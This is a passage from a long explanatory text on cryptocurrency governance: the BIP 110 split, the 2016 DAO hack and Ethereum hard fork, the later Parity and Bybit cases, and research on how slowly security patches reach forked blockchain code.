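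Tonoski was right that his node was following its rules correctly. The main chain was invalid under those rules, and the software could not show him that nearly everyone else had stayed on it.

Businesses showed little doubt about which chain to treat as Bitcoin. The day before the split, the custody provider Ripple (2026) told customers that it was neutral, ran standard Bitcoin Core and would follow the majority chain, a policy that favours whichever chain miners choose. It also told customers who ran their own nodes to make sure they would not enforce BIP 110. COIN360 reported that Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy holds a large amount of bitcoin, said exchanges, custodians and wallets were among the groups that had overwhelmingly stayed with the main network.

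BIP 110 did not by itself create a separately traded coin, and its economic relevance would depend on exchanges and wallets adopting it, according to The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026). Traders had shown little interest beforehand. Nobody accepted Lopp's public offer of a futures contract on the split, and the one working prediction market attracted only 4.6 bitcoin in bets. Two days after the split, bitcoin was at about $64,000, up slightly on the week.

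Dashjr instead said that nearly all miners had deliberately broken Bitcoin's rules on 8 August and attempted a hostile hard fork, producing an "altcoin" he called Spamcoin. His remedy was a hard fork. From block 961,640, his supporters' chain replaced Bitcoin's puzzle with one that existing Bitcoin mining machines can't solve, based on a different formula called BLAKE2b. The fork also cut the difficulty by a factor of about 4.2 million for the first block. Together, these changes ended the chain's 25-year wait and stopped Bitcoin's miners from returning to overwhelm it. But they also gave up the advantage of a soft fork, because ordinary Bitcoin nodes would never accept the new blocks, however many there were.

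The block had to contain a newspaper headline dated 30 August, so the restart came at least three weeks after the split. The block heights in Dashjr's draft imply that miners had added eight blocks under the old puzzle by then, though Lopp counts four.

### Removing an editor

Dashjr was also one of six BIP editors. Editors assign numbers and publish documents, but they can't change what any node accepts. Still, a number makes a proposal look official, and Murch accused Dashjr of trying to assign BIP 110 its number on Twitter before the mailing list had discussed the proposal. On 9 August, Murch proposed removing him as an editor, citing a conflict of interest, very little editorial work and a breakdown of trust. Dashjr called the accusations false and said Murch should be removed instead.

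About 26 hours later, the other editors revoked Dashjr's access and deleted his name from the list. There was no written procedure for appointing or removing an editor. Olaoluwa Osuntokun, a fellow editor, wrote that developers were free to champion any fork, but objected to someone bypassing the process for his own proposal while leading a rival project. Antoine Riard, another developer, agreed with the outcome but thought Dashjr should have had at least two weeks to answer, especially in August, when people are on holiday. He also wanted a written duty of neutrality, The Defiant reports.

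Riard's objection is a good one, because the chain had already stalled, an editor could do little damage in two weeks, and a temporary suspension would have prevented even that. The haste made it easier for Dashjr's supporters to say that a clique controlled the process, as Ver's side had said of Core's developers in 2017. The removal did not change the rules of either chain, and Dashjr remained in charge of Bitcoin Knots.

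### What BIP 110 suggests about 2017

Node owners could not impose BIP 110 on miners and investors who did not want it. This counts against the strongest version of the small blockers' story, in which people running nodes decide the rules and miners have to obey. Even if the count of 18,000 nodes was right, a node is cheap to run, and running one is weak evidence of how much its owner buys or sells. Lopp had predicted the failure six months earlier by comparing the wealth and business behind each side, which he calls economic weight. Bitcoin Cash had the support of billionaires and the largest maker of mining machines and still came second, whereas BIP 110's biggest backer was one of the smallest mining pools.

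So BIP 148 probably owed its success to more than its node count. About 30% of blocks already signalled for SegWit, against 2.53% for BIP 110. The code for SegWit was already in Bitcoin Core, most large companies had promised to activate it, and it offered users more room and a bug fix. Miners who gave in to BIP 148 lost little except bargaining power and perhaps ASICBoost, whereas giving in to BIP 110 would have lost them fees from data. The 2017 deadline pushed people towards an outcome that most of them could accept, and in such a case a fairly small group may be able to get the rest to follow.

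This fits the third explanation best, with miners and node owners each able to influence the timing. Investors' preferences set the limits, since miners won't keep mining a coin for long if it doesn't sell. Within them, a mining pool can delay a change for months, as SegWit's opponents did, and a credible deadline can end the delay. The third explanation also accounts for the failure of SegWit2x, which miners and companies supported without enough backing from investors.

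BIP 110 is only one case, and because miners, exchanges and investors all opposed it, its failure can't show which of them mattered most. The failure also doesn't refute Bier if his "users" include everyone who holds or accepts bitcoin, although such a broad definition makes his explanation hard to distinguish from the one about investors. Nobody knows what would have happened on 1 August 2017 if the miners had refused to follow BIP 148. Even with a third of SegWit's signalling miners behind it, the BIP 148 chain would have produced a block only every 100 minutes and taken 140 days to reach its first full difficulty reset. Its supporters would have had to persuade exchanges to list a coin that slow.

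## Reversing a theft: the DAO hard fork

The disputes over SegWit and BIP 110 were about rules for future blocks, but in the summer of 2016 Ethereum's users had to decide whether to undo something that had already happened. Someone had taken about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund that was only a program running on Ethereum. The flaw was in that program, and Ethereum itself had worked as designed.

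### How the fund lost its ether

Anyone can upload a program to Ethereum, and the program can hold ether and pay it out according to its own code. The DAO (short for decentralized autonomous organization) was a program that worked as a venture capital fund. People sent it ether, received tokens in return, and used the tokens to vote on which projects to support. A company called Slock.it wrote the code and opened the sale in April 2016. When the sale ended, The DAO held about 11.7 million ether, worth around $150 million and roughly 14% of all ether in existence. Under its terms, the code overrode any plain-language description of it.

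An investor who wanted to leave the fund had to "split" from it, which moved their share into a new copy of the fund, called a child DAO, according to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016). The ether then had to stay there for 27 days.

The split function paid out before it reduced the investor's balance. *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again* (Sirer, 2026) compares it to a cash machine that hands over the money before updating the account. Suppose an attacker is entitled to 100 ether. The attacker's program asks for a split, and The DAO sends 100 ether. The payment triggers the attacker's program to run again, and it asks for another split. The DAO still has the old balance on record, so it sends another 100. After thirty rounds, The DAO has sent 3,000 ether without updating the balance.

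In May, Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, publicly called on people to stop using The DAO. A colleague of his had warned about this type of flaw in 2014. On 12 June, Stephan Tual of Slock.it acknowledged that similar software had the flaw but wrote that The DAO was not at risk. Its developers were still putting off a fix when the attack began on 17 June, according to WithSecure (2016).

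The attacker took nearly a third of the fund, an amount estimated at the time to be worth $40 million to $60 million. Fortune (2016) quoted an open letter from someone who said they were the attacker and had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the code. Volunteers then used the same flaw to drain most of what was left into a child DAO of their own before anyone else could take it.

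The attacker's ether was also in a child DAO, so the 27-day wait applied to it. Buterin (2016) pointed this out within hours in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*. The wait gave everyone a deadline, but accounts differed on the exact date. Lange (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation in *Security Alert* that no ether could leave before 14 July, while CoinDesk later put the date at 27 July. They may have been describing different steps, because the end of the 27 days only allowed the attacker to begin a further withdrawal process.

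### The freeze that miners abandoned

Buterin first proposed a soft fork to freeze the ether. Miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs, which would give people time to discuss what to do next. A week later, Geth's developers released version 1.4.8, which let miners vote on the freeze. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained how the vote worked.

Miners were to vote by adjusting the gas limit, which caps the computation in each block. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and the sender of a transaction pays for the gas it uses. Each block's miner can move the limit slightly up or down from the previous block's. The limit was 4.7 million at the time. Miners who wanted the freeze would push it down towards 3.14 million, and the freeze would begin if the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, due around 30 June. All upgraded miners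 would then follow the result, however they had voted. Miners who hadn't upgraded counted as votes against, because their software kept the limit where it was.

The freeze seemed certain to pass. Then on 28 June, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Sirer showed on Hacking Distributed (2016) that it would let anyone flood the network at almost no cost. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker writes a transaction that makes a miner do a million pointless calculations and then, at the very end, tries to move ether out of the frozen fund.
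2. The attacker offers an extremely high fee, so miners pick this transaction ahead of honest ones.
3. A miner does all the calculations, reaches the last step and only then finds out that the freeze forbids the transaction.
4. The miner throws the transaction away and gets no fee. The attacker still has the money and sends another.

Ethereum normally prevents this by charging even for failed transactions. But its rules didn't recognize touching a frozen fund as a reason for a transaction to fail. If a miner had recorded such a failure and charged for it, other nodes would have rejected the block. The miner could only leave the transaction out and go unpaid for running it. In the worst case, most blocks would have been empty.

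Hess and his co-authors found no good defence. Miners could search each transaction for the fund's address, but an attacker can disguise the address so that it appears only when the program runs. Ordinary nodes could test transactions before passing them on, but an attacker could write one that behaved well until a certain block number. Less gas per transaction, or a ban on accounts that sent these transactions, would have reduced the damage without preventing it. (This was the flooding problem that Buterin later described to Maxwell.)

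In an alert the same day, Lange told miners to go back to version 1.4.7 or run the new version without the freeze option, and said there was no hurry. The miners reversed their votes, and the developers withdrew the release. Ether's price fell by about 10%. The retreat was easy because the freeze was not yet active and miners could still stop it by changing a setting.

Some people close to Slock.it complained that the three researchers should have reported the flaw privately. Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* replied that nobody could exploit the flaw unless miners adopted the freeze, and that miners needed to know about the flaw before they finished voting. The researchers had also told Ethereum's lead developers first and held back working attack code. Their reasoning seems right, and it doesn't conflict with the case for keeping the Geth flaws of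 2020 and 2021 secret, because those flaws were already present on nodes worldwide.

### For and against taking the ether back

That left a hard fork or no action. In IBTimes' *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin*, Buterin argued that a hard fork was more democratic because the whole community has to take part, whereas a few large miners can carry out a soft fork. He thought the worst result of doing nothing was that a thief would get away with more than $40 million. Sirer expected doing nothing to lead to a long fight, with attackers and defenders splitting the fund into smaller and smaller child DAOs until none was worth attacking, and every node doing the extra work. Sirer also thought that undoing one mistake so early in a system's life would set no precedent.

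Others worried about the amount stolen because the attacker held about 5% of all ether and Ethereum already planned to replace miners with people who deposited ether. Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, a history by opponents of the fork, says the designers of that future system denied that the attacker's holdings would endanger it.

Alex Van de Sande, a designer at the Ethereum Foundation, had spoken against a hard fork. He told IBTimes that he did not want a world in which "a very wealthy minority, or a very angry majority" could take people's property. But he had realised that a fork would always be possible, whether or not the community carried out this one. After that he stopped taking sides and worked on better voting tools.

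Exchange operators had objected from the first day. Shin's *Will ETH Survive?* recounts a group chat in which Dino Mark, an Ethereum insider, asked them to stop trading and called for a rollback, which would have undone everyone's transactions since the attack. Mark predicted that ether would otherwise fall to 50 cents, and cited Bitcoin's 2013 split as a precedent. Philip Potter of Bitfinex answered that if a supposedly leaderless network reversed a transaction, governments would know they could demand the same. Tristan D'Agosta of Poloniex thought an unreliable blockchain would frighten the market more than a theft. Mark's precedent was also weak, because in 2013 the developers had to choose between two existing chains, and nobody proposed taking coins from a particular person.

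*Genesis* adds that The DAO's investors had agreed to be bound by its code, and that Ethereum had advertised "unstoppable applications". It argues that a fork would expose everyone who used Ethereum to the risk of a split so that one group could recover its money. It also argues that the fork was unnecessary. The volunteers already held about 70% of the fund, and they could have followed the attacker into each new child DAO and blocked every withdrawal until the attacker gave up or investigators learned who it was.

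For that last argument to hold, the volunteers would have had to meet one deadline after another for as long as the attacker kept trying. Shin and her sources did not publicly name their suspect until 2022, although people might have searched harder if the ether had still been at stake. The objection about precedent is stronger, and later events tested it.

### A coin vote and a default setting

*To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) set out the plan on 15 July. At block 1,920,000, nodes running the new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its children to a new program that did little except pay token holders 1 ether for every 100 tokens. Everyone else's transactions would stand, so this was not a rollback. The fork edited balances directly, as a bank might edit a few lines in its ledger. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the formal record, calls this an "irregular state change" and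 notes that none of Ethereum's general rules changed.

The developers still had to choose what Geth would do when a user expressed no preference. Many people would install the upgrade as a routine matter, without meaning to choose a chain. They would stay on the old chain if following the fork required an extra command, and move to the new one if refusing the fork required it. Jeffrey Wilcke, who then led the Geth team, wrote that the Ethereum Foundation could not make this decision and left it to a vote of ether holders on a website called Carbonvote.

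In the comments on AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), the investor William Mougayar described how the vote worked. A voter sent a transaction of 0 ether to one address for yes or another for no, and the website weighted each vote by the balance of the account that sent it. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) gives the result as 87.28% in favour.

Only 4.5% of all ether took part in the vote, according to Buterin, or 6% according to *Genesis*. Voters had very little notice. The count took place at block 1,894,000, 26,000 blocks before the fork. At 14 seconds per block, that is a little over four days, so the count fell on about 16 July, the day after Wilcke's announcement. *Genesis* puts the notice at 12 hours and complains that half the planet was asleep.

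It also reports that a single address cast a quarter of the votes. This probably didn't change the result, because even if that address voted yes, 83% of the remaining votes were in favour. The low turnout is a more serious problem. Turnout was 4.5%, so the yes votes represented about 3.9% of all ether, while The DAO had raised 14%. Its investors could have cast all the yes votes with ether they held elsewhere, and they had an obvious reason to vote.

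In a later essay, Buterin describes further weaknesses of coin votes. A small holder's vote almost never changes the result, so a small bribe may be enough to buy it. An exchange can also vote with its customers' deposits. Carbonvote ignored votes from addresses known to belong to exchanges, which was possible because the vote was only advisory and anyone could reject a badly run count. Buterin still wants coin votes as one signal among several, because no one can create 10 million ether the way they can create a crowd of fake accounts on social media.

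Geth's developers made the fork the default and added an "oppose-dao-fork" option for people who wanted the old chain. Mist, a program for ordinary users, asked them to choose. The default only affected people who upgraded. A model hub makes a similar choice when it decides which version of a model people get by default, and it too can only influence people who download again.

Mining pools held their own polls. At Ethpool, 65% of the votes were against the fork, apparently after someone rented mining machines to swing the result. Ethpool supported the fork anyway, because all the other major pools were doing so and it would not risk its miners' income on a chain that would probably die.

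Buterin (2016) announced in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork took effect on 20 July with about 85% of miners supporting it and moved about 12 million ether. CoinDesk reported that investors claimed roughly 43% of that ether within about six hours. The new chain's first ten blocks had to carry the text "dao-hard-fork", which gave it the wipeout protection that Bitcoin's big-block clients long lacked.

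### Why the old chain survived

Some miners kept extending the old chain, which became known as Ethereum Classic. Its declaration of independence (Ethereum Classic, 2016) described the chain as the original blockchain, "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference".

Ethereum Classic nearly stopped on its first day. Kiffer, Levin and Mislove ran nodes on both chains and estimate in *Stick a fork in it* that Classic lost about 90% of its network at once. At the worst point, blocks that should have come every 14 seconds took more than 20 minutes on average. Classic was back to normal speed in two days because Ethereum adjusted its mining difficulty after every block. The BIP 110 chain would have waited more than a year for its first adjustment.

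The exchange Poloniex listed Classic's coin three days after the fork. Many supporters of the fork sold theirs at whatever price they could get, as low as 0.01 ether. About a week later the coin reached 0.4 ether, according to *Genesis*. Kiffer and colleagues found that as mining difficulty on the new chain fell over the first two weeks, difficulty on Classic rose to match, which suggests that some miners returned to Classic. Miners could switch easily because they used ordinary graphics cards that worked equally well on either chain.

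From then on, a miner could expect almost the same income in dollars from a given amount of computing on either chain. If Classic's coin was worth a tenth as much as Ethereum's, it attracted about a tenth as much mining power. This differs from the coordination game of Biais and colleagues, in which a coin's value depends on how many miners support it. On Classic, traders set the price and miners followed it, so the chain could stay small for years without collapsing. By 2026 its coins were worth far less than 1% as much as Ethereum's, Sirer writes, but it was still running.

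The fork did not reverse the theft on the old chain, Ethereum Classic. After the fork, the volunteers stopped contesting the attacker's withdrawals there, and the attacker took about 3.5 million Classic coins. Investors eventually got back the Classic coins that the volunteers had secured.

### One signature, two payments

After the split, everyone who had owned ether owned the same amount on both chains, with the same addresses and keys. A signed payment didn't specify which chain it was for, so someone could copy it from one chain and submit it on the other. Bitcoin exchanges would worry about the same kind of replay attack in 2017.

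Exchanges were the easiest victims. A customer could deposit 100 ether, withdraw it, and copy the exchange's signed payment to Classic to receive 100 of the exchange's Classic coins as well. The customer could then deposit the ether again and repeat the process. CoinDesk reported that the Chinese exchange Yunbi lost 40,000 Classic coins this way, and that another exchange, BTC-e, found that its customers had drained its holdings as they moved funds to Poloniex. Yunbi covered the loss itself and paid its customers what they were owed.

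Buterin's announcement on 20 July did mention the danger, so *Genesis* isn't quite right to accuse the fork's supporters of failing even to warn people. But the announcement also told users with no interest in the old chain that they didn't need to worry, which was poor advice for a business holding other people's coins. CoinDesk quoted a Coinbase employee as saying that the Foundation had advised the exchange not to guard against copied payments.

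The people promoting the fork had a reason not to prepare openly for a split. Doing so would have signalled that they expected one, which might have encouraged miners to stay on the old chain. Poloniex later said that Foundation representatives had repeatedly assured it that the community had little or no interest in that chain. The exchanges lost money because of that optimism. Users could protect themselves by sending their coins through a program that behaved differently on each chain, but Classic's developers did not add general protection until January 2017.

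### Parity and Bybit ask for the same treatment

Sirer had predicted that the fork would set no precedent. The first serious test came in November 2017, when a user took control of a shared program that hundreds of Parity wallets relied on and deleted it, apparently by accident. The wallets froze with more than 500,000 ether inside. In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, who worked for Parity, proposed EIP-999, a hard fork that would put a repaired copy of the program back. (EIPs are Ethereum's equivalent of BIPs.)

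In some ways this was an easier case than The DAO. Nobody had stolen the ether, so the fork would take nothing from anyone, and there was no deadline. Yet in a vote weighted by coin holdings, about 55% opposed EIP-999 and about 39% supported it. Opponents objected that a company was asking the whole network to bear the consequences of the company's mistake, and many feared another split like the one that produced Ethereum Classic. Parity said it did not intend to split the chain, and no Ethereum upgrade ever included the change.

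In a 2019 online poll, Buterin asked how much ether would have to be at stake in a theft before people would support a fork like the one in 2016. Respondents had no money at stake in their answers. The Defiant reported that 63% of the almost 14,600 respondents said intervention was never acceptable.

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit. They had tampered with the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff unknowingly signed away control of a wallet. The FBI blamed North Korea. Several well-known figures in the industry asked whether Ethereum could reverse the theft, and Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation explained why it couldn't. The DAO's ether had been stuck in a known place for a month, whereas Bybit's was moving through exchanges and other programs within hours. A reversal would also have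 undone trades by people who had nothing to do with the theft, and some of those trades included transactions outside Ethereum that no fork could undo. Bybit borrowed and bought enough ether to repay its customers.

### What made 2016 different

| | Share of all ether affected | Could a fork still reach it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | about 14% | yes, for about a month | returned to investors |
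| Parity wallets, 2017 | about 0.5% | yes, indefinitely | still frozen |
| Bybit, 2025 | about 0.3% | for a few hours at most | no fork |

The 2016 rescue depended on the waiting period, and the lack of one is enough to explain why the Bybit theft wasn't reversed. Damage from a flawed AI model is usually more like Bybit's than The DAO's. If a model helps someone write a convincing fraudulent email, nobody can repair the harm by editing a shared record.

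But the waiting period can't be the whole explanation, because a fork could have restored the Parity wallets at any time. The amount of ether probably mattered more. The DAO's losses were spread so widely through a small community that a large part of it wanted the money back, including many influential people. According to *Genesis*, all eleven of The DAO's curators, who vetted its proposals, had worked for the Ethereum project or the Foundation. Parity's frozen ether belonged to far fewer people, and more than half of it belonged to a single project led by one of Parity's founders.

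The first fork also made a second one harder. In July 2016 supporters could still believe that the old chain would die within days, but by 2018 people had seen Ethereum Classic survive and exchanges lose money.

A split would also be much more disruptive now. Christine Kim, who studied Ethereum's governance for the investment company Galaxy, points to the lending services, digital dollars and secondary networks that people have since built on Ethereum. After a split, many of them would have to choose one chain. A digital dollar, for example, has only one real dollar behind it, so its issuer can honour it on only one chain.

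Three cases are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered. They suggest that Sirer has been mostly right about precedent so far, though partly because the fork went badly enough to discourage another attempt. Potter's fear that a government would demand a reversal remains harder to dismiss. Van de Sande's point also still holds, since nothing in the software prevents a future majority from carrying out another reversal.

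### Freezing bitcoin before anyone can steal it

The next large test may come in Bitcoin. Owners prove that a bitcoin is theirs with a digital signature made using a secret key, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out that key from the matching public key. Roughly a quarter of all bitcoin is at addresses whose public keys are already visible on the blockchain. This includes coins from the earliest years, many of which probably belong to Satoshi Nakamoto or to people who have lost their keys.

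In July 2025 Jameson Lopp and several co-authors drafted a plan to freeze such coins. Bitcoin would first need a new type of address that a quantum computer can't break. Three years after it became available, nodes would stop accepting payments to the old types. Two years later they would reject every payment that relied on an old signature, which would freeze any coins their owners had not moved. A possible later step would let some owners recover their coins by proving they knew the phrase from which their wallet had generated its keys. The plan is still a proposal, and its five-year countdown has not begun.

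Lopp argues that if nobody acts, the coins will go to whoever first builds a quantum computer that can steal them, and that everyone else will suffer when the thief sells them. Opponents answer that freezing the coins is also confiscation. They say it would punish people for being in prison, in a coma or inattentive, and would break the promise that a valid key is always enough to spend a coin. A compromise called Hourglass would let miners include only one of the oldest exposed coins in each block, so a thief could still take them but could sell them only slowly.

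Unlike the DAO fork, Lopp's freeze would be a soft fork that applies a general rule to everyone, gives years of notice and takes effect before a theft. The flooding problem that ended Ethereum's freeze would not arise, because a Bitcoin node can see what kind of signature a payment uses without running a long program. But the quarter of all bitcoin at risk is a larger share than The DAO had of ether, so far more people have a stake in the decision than in the Parity or Bybit cases, and many of them want opposite things. Owners who can move their coins gain from a freeze that keeps stolen coins off the market, while those who can't would lose their coins, and owners who have died or lost their keys can't take part in the argument.

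## How long fixes take to reach copied code

On 26 September 2018, someone created 235 million coins out of nothing on Pigeoncoin, a small currency that runs on code copied from Bitcoin. The attacker used CVE-2018-17144, the flaw that let a miner spend the same coin twice in one transaction. Bitcoin's developers had released a patch eight days earlier and published the full details six days earlier.

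The fake coins were worth only about $15,000 but equalled roughly a quarter of Pigeoncoin's supply, according to CoinDesk's *'Bitcoin Bug' Exploited on Crypto Fork as Attacker Prints 235 Million Pigeoncoins*. One of the few exchanges that listed the coin suspended trading. Pigeoncoin's developers then copied Bitcoin's patch, which they could have done a week earlier. The Next Web's *Hackers exploit Bitcoin inflation bug to print 235M fake Pigeoncoins* (2018) describes the attack as the first successful use of the flaw in the wild.

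Pigeoncoin had its own chain, so Bitcoin's upgraded miners could not protect it. Pigeoncoin's developers had to notice the fix, copy it and publish a release, and then its miners had to upgrade. The time between a fix in the original project and its release in a copy is called the patch delay, and it can last years.

### Dating a copied patch

It is often hard to tell when a project adopted a fix, even though these projects keep their code in Git, a tool that records every change with a date. The developers of a copy often take in Bitcoin's changes by "rebasing", which means starting again from a newer version of Bitcoin and reapplying their own changes on top. Bitcoin's patches keep their original dates, so if a copy rebases in 2017, a Bitcoin patch from 2014 appears in its history as a change from 2014. The only sign of when the copy adopted the patch is the fresh timestamp that Git puts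 on the copy's own reapplied changes. The next rebase overwrites that timestamp, and Git eventually deletes the older versions of those changes.

*Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way around this. GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, keeps basic information about discarded changes and returns it to anyone who has a change's identifier. GH Archive, a separate service, has logged public activity on GitHub, including those identifiers, since 2011. The researchers' tool, GitWatch, combines the two sources to rebuild the discarded history, then looks for the earliest change that the copy's developers made on top of the Bitcoin patch.

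This gives three possible dates: the timestamp on that change, GitHub's record of its upload, and the first official release that included it. GitWatch reports the earliest, which can make a copy look much faster than it was. For one Bitcoin rule change, the three dates gave delays of 147, 244 and 958 days for Dogecoin. Dogecoin's release history supports 958, but the study's results list 147. GitWatch can also make a copy look slower than it was. If the copy's developers write their own fix and rebase two years later, GitWatch dates the fix to the rebase.

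The researchers traced 47 Bitcoin patches into five currencies. The average delay ranged from 115 days in Litecoin to 520 in DigiByte, and only Litecoin consistently adopted patches within a year.

Some of the longest delays ended at almost the same time. Bitcoin's developers wrote one patch in February 2014 and two more in November 2015, all to stop an attacker from blocking the delivery of data to nodes. The patches reached DigiByte after 1,089, 437 and 431 days, respectively, so all three arrived within about a day of each other in early February 2017. They reached Monacoin the same week. The developers of both currencies had evidently imported years of Bitcoin's changes at once, so the delay for each patch had little to do with its urgency.

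Such bulk imports also bring in unannounced fixes. In September 2017 Bitcoin's developers learned of CVE-2017-18350, a flaw that could let a malicious proxy server (a machine that relays a user's traffic) take over the user's computer. Only users who had configured their software to use a proxy were affected. The developers wrote a patch within two days but kept the flaw quiet until June 2019. Dogecoin had the patch after 91 days, DigiByte after 140, and Monacoin and Litecoin after 151. Dash's developers added it in November 2019, five months after the flaw became public. A silent patch can therefore protect a copy whose developers import everything, but developers who pick individual fixes have no reason to pick one that isn't labelled as a fix.

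### Patches that never arrived

Delay can't be measured for a patch that never reaches a copy. In *BlockScope*, Yi, Fang and colleagues (2022) also looked for these missing patches. They checked 11 code forks of Bitcoin and five of Ethereum for 32 Bitcoin patches from 2017 to 2020 and six more recent ones from Ethereum.

Their tool picks out distinctive names in the lines around a patch, uses them to find the matching place in the copy, and checks whether the code there looks more like the version before the patch or after it. It allows for renamed variables and moved or added lines. It found 101 unpatched flaws and raised nine false alarms. The researchers found nine more flaws by hand, for a total of 110.

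Of these, 41 were already in the code when developers first copied it. Developers imported another 25 later, along with newer features from Bitcoin or Ethereum. The remaining 44 came from a series of changes rather than a single faulty one, and appeared only once a copy contained the whole series. One flaw, CVE-2021-3401, could let an attacker run malicious code through a wallet's graphical interface. Dash, Ravencoin and Bitcoin Gold had it from the start, while Dogecoin and DigiByte imported it in a later update. Updating from the original can therefore introduce a flaw, if developers stop at a version that contains the flaw but not its fix.

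Ethereum's code forks fixed a larger share of their flaws than Bitcoin's did, and released the fixes much faster. They had fixed 19 of 25 flaws, compared with 119 of 223 in Bitcoin's forks. They released half of their fixes within about 100 days, while most of the Bitcoin forks with enough data released fewer than a fifth of theirs within 200 days.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Bitcoin forks. All six Ethereum patches fixed flaws listed in the public vulnerability catalogue, but only four of the 32 Bitcoin patches did. The researchers also measured delay from when a developer wrote the original patch. Ethereum's developers released every patch within 22 days, while Bitcoin's sometimes took most of a year, so the delay measured for a fork that waited for an official Bitcoin release included that time.

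Four currencies appear in both studies:

| Currency | Average delay, from Andreina and colleagues | Flaws fixed, from Yi and colleagues | Flaws still open, from Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litecoin | 115 days | 22 | 6 |
| Dogecoin | 185 days | 1 | 16 |
| Dash | 188 days | 10 | 10 |
| DigiByte | 520 days | 14 | 11 |

DigiByte was the slowest currency in the first study, but in the second it was the only Bitcoin fork that kept pace with Bitcoin's own releases. Both findings could be right, because the studies cover different years and a project that imports in bulk looks quick on any patch written shortly before an import. DigiByte's good result also counts only the 14 patches that reached it and leaves out the 11 that didn't. Ranking projects by delay alone will favour those that skip the difficult patches.

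Yi and colleagues reported every flaw they found. By July 2022, developers of the Bitcoin forks had fixed 30 of the 104 and accepted nine more. They had acknowledged 33 without saying they would fix them, rejected four and left 28 unanswered. Dogecoin's developers fixed 11 of their 16, and DigiByte's did not reply about any of their 11.

### What goes with a short delay

Yi and colleagues found that developers were more willing to act when a flaw had a catalogue number. Dogecoin's team quickly released a new version after fixing two numbered flaws, but kept several unnumbered ones on a to-do list. DigiByte's developers, however, ignored the same two numbered flaws. Developers may also have been responding to a flaw's severity rather than its number, since people tend to request numbers for the more serious flaws.

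Publicity probably matters more than the number. Litecoin, Dash and Monacoin all had the patch for CVE-2018-17144 within a day. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Attack of the Clones*, searched 510 currencies for 11 flaws that Bitcoin had fixed, using code from about a year after that episode. They found at least one of the 11 in 80.6% of the currencies, but CVE-2018-17144 in only 5.3%. A less famous flaw from 2013, which lets an attacker exhaust a node's memory, was still in 57.7%, although it had a number too. (The gap is partly a matter of age, because projects that copied Bitcoin before 2017 and never updated didn't have the 2018 flaw.)

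Staying close to the original's current code also helps, because a patch fits easily only where the surrounding code still matches. Choi and colleagues identified 157 currencies that had probably started from Bitcoin's code. About a third were still at least 90% identical to the version they had started from, but only six were that close to Bitcoin's latest version. Of those at least 95% similar to their starting version, 70.6% had left the market or become known as scams or inactive by 2021.

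Copied code can still receive fixes after large changes. Qtum's developers replaced mining with staking and added Ethereum-style programs, yet Yi and colleagues found 28 patches in place and no unfixed flaws.

The number of code changes is a poor measure of active maintenance because developers can make many trivial ones. One currency's code changed every two or three hours on average, but most of the edits that Choi and colleagues inspected were to things like comments and icons. When they sorted projects by how often developers changed the code, the least active group averaged 1.8 open flaws per project, a group in between averaged 1.3, and the most active group averaged 1.6.

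A better test is whether anyone acts on a warning. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) used an archive of more than five billion code changes to trace known flaws from original projects of all kinds into their copies. The latest version of 1.7 million copies appeared to lack a fix that existed elsewhere. Most of these are probably personal copies that nobody relies on, so the researchers narrowed the list to popular projects and confirmed 135 serious cases by hand. Their warnings drew 13 replies, nine of which confirmed the flaw. The maintainers of a version of Linux for Sony phones fixed theirs within days. Most of the others who replied admitted the problem but lacked the people to fix it.

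Even a healthy project can take weeks to copy over a security fix. The developers of Neovim, an independent offshoot of the text editor Vim, took a median of 37 days to bring over Vim's security patches, according to *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (2024). More than a quarter of the patches took over three months.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) followed about 34,000 changes through popular projects and their actively maintained copies. Waiting for copies to import a change took up 72.9% of the time from when it was written to when the last of those copies adopted it. Copies whose developers imported changes more often were further behind on average, perhaps because the developers chose some changes and postponed others. The researchers also reviewed 153 cases where a project seemed to lack a security fix from a related one, and judged that 83 were probably real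 flaws.

Sometimes a copy has no maintainer left to import fixes. Many programs unpacked archive files with tokio-tar, a copy of an older library. When a serious flaw came to light in 2025, tokio-tar's maintainers had abandoned it, and most of its users hadn't noticed. With no patch coming, users had to switch to a different copy that was still maintained. People who rely on a derivative AI model could face the same problem if its maker loses interest.

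### Who hears about a flaw early

Bitcoin Cash's developers knew of CVE-2018-17144 from the start because one of them had found it. Bitcoin Core also contacted "other affected systems" before it published the full details, but Pigeoncoin was not among the thousand most valuable currencies, so it was unlikely to receive a private warning.

*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosures in Cryptocurrencies* (Böhme, Eckey and colleagues, 2020) points out that anyone who knows of a flaw in a cryptocurrency can easily profit from it anonymously. A person on a private warning list could therefore steal money as well as leak the warning. By 2022 there were more than 11,000 currencies, and an attacker could always launch another to get onto the list. Early warnings therefore tend to go to large projects whose developers the senders already know. The small copies left out are often the least able to react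 quickly.

Andreina and colleagues want developers to warn the maintainers of every copy before disclosing a flaw. They also suggest a more practical step: using GitWatch to see which copies already have the fix and timing the announcement accordingly. This needs no secret list, but someone still has to decide how long to wait for the slowest copies. Dash still didn't have the fix for CVE-2017-18350 after 21 months.

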